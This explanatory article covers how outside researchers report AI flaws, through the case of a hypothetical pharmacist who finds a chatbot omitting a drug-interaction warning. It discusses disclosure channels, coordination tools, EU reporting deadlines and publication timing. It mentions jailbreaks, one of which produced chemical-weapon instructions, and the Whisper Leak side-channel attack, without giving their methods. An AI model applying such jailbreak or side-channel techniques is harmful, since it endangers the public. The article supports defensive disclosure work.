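Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting a finding. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no such channel. Among companies that build the underlying models, only 8% lacked one.

Even if the pharmacist finds a channel, the flaw she found may fall outside its scope. Of the policies that mentioned harmful or insecure output, 10 accepted such reports and 12 excluded them. One policy accepted reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and six excluded them. Companies were far more willing to accept reports of one customer gaining access to another's data. Their stated reasons for excluding AI flaws were that the model was behaving as expected, the harm was hard to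 demonstrate, the fault couldn't be reproduced consistently, or nobody could patch it directly.

Some of these reasons are sensible for a security team, which may not know how to judge medical advice, but the company still needs somebody who does. Longpre and Appel want developers to run flaw-reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Reporters could stay anonymous and still discuss the fix with the company, which an ordinary email address doesn't easily allow. The programme would also include published rules for testing and a safe harbour.

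The feedback buttons in chatbots are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described trying Google's in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had nowhere to explain a method that produced many unsafe answers. The pharmacist would have the same difficulty reporting a pattern across 600 conversations.

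### Is it really a flaw?

The developer may confirm the researcher's figures and still disagree with her conclusion. It could argue that the chatbot tells everyone to consult a doctor, or that forgetting an earlier message is a known limit of the product. There is no clear line between a safe model and a broken one that could settle the dispute.

*FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The pharmacist can use this definition to hold the developer to any promise that its chatbot warns users of serious medical risks. Without such a promise, she has to argue about what users may reasonably expect, and a company can defend a low standard by not putting any standard in writing.

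*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an independent panel to judge disputes and fuller documentation of what each model is for. Organisers tried this at the hacker conference DEF CON, where hundreds of participants attacked a model. According to the *FLARE-AI* paper, participants received a description of the model's purpose and limits, had to support their reports with statistics, and could take disputes to a panel. The event showed that the procedure can work when the organisers define the model's purpose beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the procedure would work in a dispute with a company that has money or a lawsuit at stake and hasn't agreed to accept the panel's decision.

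### Who else has to know?

The pharmacist repeats her test on two rival chatbots and finds failure rates of 5% and 9%. She also learns that an online pharmacy runs its assistant on the first developer's model. Four companies now need her report, and the first developer has little reason to share it with its competitors.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for such cases. It would send each report to everyone who can help fix the problem, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role for software since 1988, passing reports between researchers and software companies.

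The proposal has led to an early working tool. On 1 July 2026 its backers released FLARE-AI, a website where a reporter fills in one form and chooses who should get it. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and the site suggests recipients based on the answers. By default, the site keeps no copy of the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

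Reports made through FLARE-AI can go to CERT, among other destinations. CERT's experts review them and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT can also give a flaw a public identification number. It is unclear how its experts would treat the pharmacist's report, because their methods come from cybersecurity and her chatbot has no security hole.

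Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information with each other about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as limited to national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it probably wouldn't cover a missed warning about sleeping pills. The paper also finds little detail on how companies use the agreement.

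Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that confidentiality terms may also prevent people who report a jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bug bounties from warning a second company with the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model explicitly allows such warnings and doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend the model over its cyber capabilities, so outside pressure may have helped bring about the change.

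Easier reporting won't help much if nobody has time to read the reports. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in software security research, found that most software flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed, and that how a report reaches the code's owner appears to affect whether the flaw gets fixed. A service that sends every complaint to 12 companies could bury the pharmacist's careful study among thousands of screenshots. The standard report includes failure rates and tags to help prevent this, but someone still has to sort the reports.

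### When can she publish?

Suppose the first developer receives the report on Monday, 1 February 2027. The EU code limits delays in publication to 30 business days from the day the company learns of the findings. Counting from the next day, that period ends on Monday, 15 March, or on 16 March if the American public holiday on 15 February doesn't count as a business day. The 90 calendar days customary in software security would end on 2 May, almost seven weeks later.

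| Arrangement | How long the finding stays private | If the report arrives on 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Up to 30 business days, longer in exceptional cases | Until 15 March |
| Customary software disclosure | 90 days | Until 2 May |
| Zero Day Initiative, a programme for reporting software flaws | 120 days for the company to fix the flaw | Until 1 June |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Until the researcher has coordinated the timing with Anthropic | No fixed date |
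| Private bug bounty at OpenAI or Anthropic | Until the company consents | No fixed date |

The pharmacist used an ordinary account and isn't an evaluator selected under the code, so she can choose when to publish, subject to the developer's terms.

The case for waiting to publish is strongest when the finding would help an attacker. Someone who posts a working method for getting weapons advice from a chatbot gives it to everyone before the developer can block it. Waiting also gives the developer time to find mistakes in the study. Even a report that a chatbot missed a drug warning needs some care, because an alarming headline could frighten patients into suddenly stopping a medicine they need.

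But users can trigger the flaw the pharmacist found without reading her paper, and they face that risk every day without knowing it. Suppose 2,000 people a day have the kind of conversation she tested. At a failure rate of 12%, 240 of them get no warning, which adds up to about 10,000 people over the 42 days of the EU period and 21,600 over 90 days. Many will already know about the danger or ask a doctor, but some won't. Publication also pressures the developer to fix the flaw. *FLARE-AI* cites research on software which found that disclosure by outsiders made companies repair flaws much faster.

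The two considerations justify different delays for different flaws. For a jailbreak, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the developer fixes the flaw or a set period passes. For the missed warning, a 90-day wait would mostly protect the developer's reputation, so the pharmacist could give the developer a week or two to check her figures and then tell users to ask a pharmacist before combining the two medicines.

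### How the authorities find out

The pharmacist's finding isn't a serious incident under the EU code, because nobody has been hurt as far as she knows. That changes if a user takes both medicines after a conversation with the chatbot and dies. Signatories then have to send a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm, as the full text from Zacherl sets out:

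| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If the family shows the company the conversation on 8 March, the first report is due by 18 March. If the user survives with serious harm to her health, the company has until 23 March. Exceptional circumstances can justify a later report.

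In the first report, the company describes the harm, the events that led to it, the model involved and its own response. It can add the root cause later, along with any patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the case, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The pharmacist's report could affect this procedure even though she knows nothing about the death. A company that has her figures on file can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect its chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that a company might avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this explains any company's silence. Avoiding reports is harder for signatories of the code, because they promise to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report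 serious incidents to the company or to the authorities.

A finding can also force a company to revise its Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, it must do so when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the systemic risks acceptable has been seriously weakened. The code's examples are:

- a condition that the company named in advance as undermining its case has come about
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have materially changed or will do so, for example through further training or new tools
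- people use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different products
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially wrong

The missed warning would matter here mainly if the company had listed harm to public health among its systemic risks. If it had relied on tests with short conversations, the pharmacist's figures would be good evidence that its assessment was wrong.

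The measure gives the company "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the revision. The company must normally give the AI Office access to the revision within five business days of approving it. But if a deliberate change to the model makes the revision necessary, the company must finish the revision and the risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. Substantial retraining might count as such a change, but a new line about painkillers in the system prompt probably wouldn't.

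The pharmacist can also contact the AI Office herself, but FLARE-AI doesn't format her report for that office. FLARE-AI's developers describe it as a tool for coordination rather than legal compliance.

### What public databases miss

Several public databases collect AI failures. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and its editors review each one. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, up to December 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also tracks hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts reports of flaws that may not have hurt anyone yet, so it would suit the pharmacist better than a list of incidents.

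These collections can show a developer or regulator that a kind of harm happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many conversations went well. A chatbot that appears in 40 entries may be more dangerous than one that appears in four, or it may have ten times as many users and more reporters watching it.

The databases also depend on somebody connecting the harm to a chatbot. If the poor sleeper arrives in hospital barely breathing, her doctor will record the two medicines and may never ask about a chatbot. Slow harms are even easier to miss, because a person who puts off seeing a doctor for four months doesn't create an event that a journalist can report. The databases will therefore contain too many dramatic cases and too few ordinary ones. Developers could partly correct this by searching their own records for conversations like those in the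 pharmacist's study.

Piao and colleagues linked 320 of the incidents to 47 companies and compared them with the companies' disclosure policies. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, but the companies mainly asked for reports of technical vulnerabilities.

### A repair that lasts

The developer can fix the missed warning by adding an instruction to the system prompt, filtering answers about medicines, or training the model further. Adding an instruction is quickest, but the chatbot may then warn people about harmless pills so often that they stop reading the warnings. An instruction in the developer's own app also won't fix the problem for the online pharmacy, which writes its own system prompt.

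When the pharmacist repeats her test, the warning is missing in 18 of 600 conversations, or 3%. She and the developer have to decide whether that is low enough, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw completely. With 2,000 such conversations a day, 60 people a day would still get no warning. Even if the warning had appeared in all 600 conversations, she could only say that the failure rate was probably below 0.5%.

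A researcher's repeat test is more reliable if she has held back some of her conversations, so that the developer can't train the model on them. She could give the developer 300 as examples and keep the rest for checking.

The flaw can also return in the next version of the model, because training may change its behavior and the old instruction may have less effect. The developer should therefore run the test before every release, and the pharmacist should repeat hers when a new version comes out.

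### How often do developers act?

No published figures show how many outside reports AI developers receive, how many lead to a repair or how long repairs take. In July 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI judged more than a year later that they had kept the promise unevenly. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of companies whose disclosure policies mention AI commit to some standard of service, typically a response time, compared with 31% of those whose policies cover only traditional flaws. These policies show only what companies intend to do, and a company can meet its response time without repairing the flaw.

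The best evidence of what happens to a finding comes from a single flaw that researchers reported to many companies. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which extracts private information from by-products of a system's operation, such as the timing of its data traffic. In June 2025 the researchers began reporting it to 28 language model providers. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral AI by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several hadn't answered, despite repeated reminders, when the researchers published in November.

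Two to four months is roughly the customary window in software security, and longer than the EU code normally allows. But the leak was a security flaw with a technical remedy, so the companies that fixed it might be slower to correct bad medical advice. In October 2025, two months after xAI had fixed the leak, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. One case can't show how xAI treats such reports in general, but this one concerned a serious risk.

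Researchers with better connections get more attention. When the American government's testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Their account may be too negative, because both want a new reporting system and people are more likely to write about a bad experience than a good one. The companies could easily correct any false impression by publishing their figures.

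Software security has better records, though they also have gaps. The Zero Day Initiative publishes the date of each report and each release, so the *SoK* review could establish that the time from report to fix hasn't noticeably changed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) looked at open, machine-readable records of 3,756 software flaws that attackers had exploited. None of the records included the date someone reported the flaw to the company, so they couldn't be used to calculate how quickly the company responded.

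AI developers could avoid that gap by recording the dates on which they received each report, confirmed the flaw and repaired it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a system that would let outsiders track whether and how developers address their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house publish the time to repair for each model. Without either system, the pharmacist can still include her own dates in her paper, such as the date she repeated the test, along with the failure rate she found.
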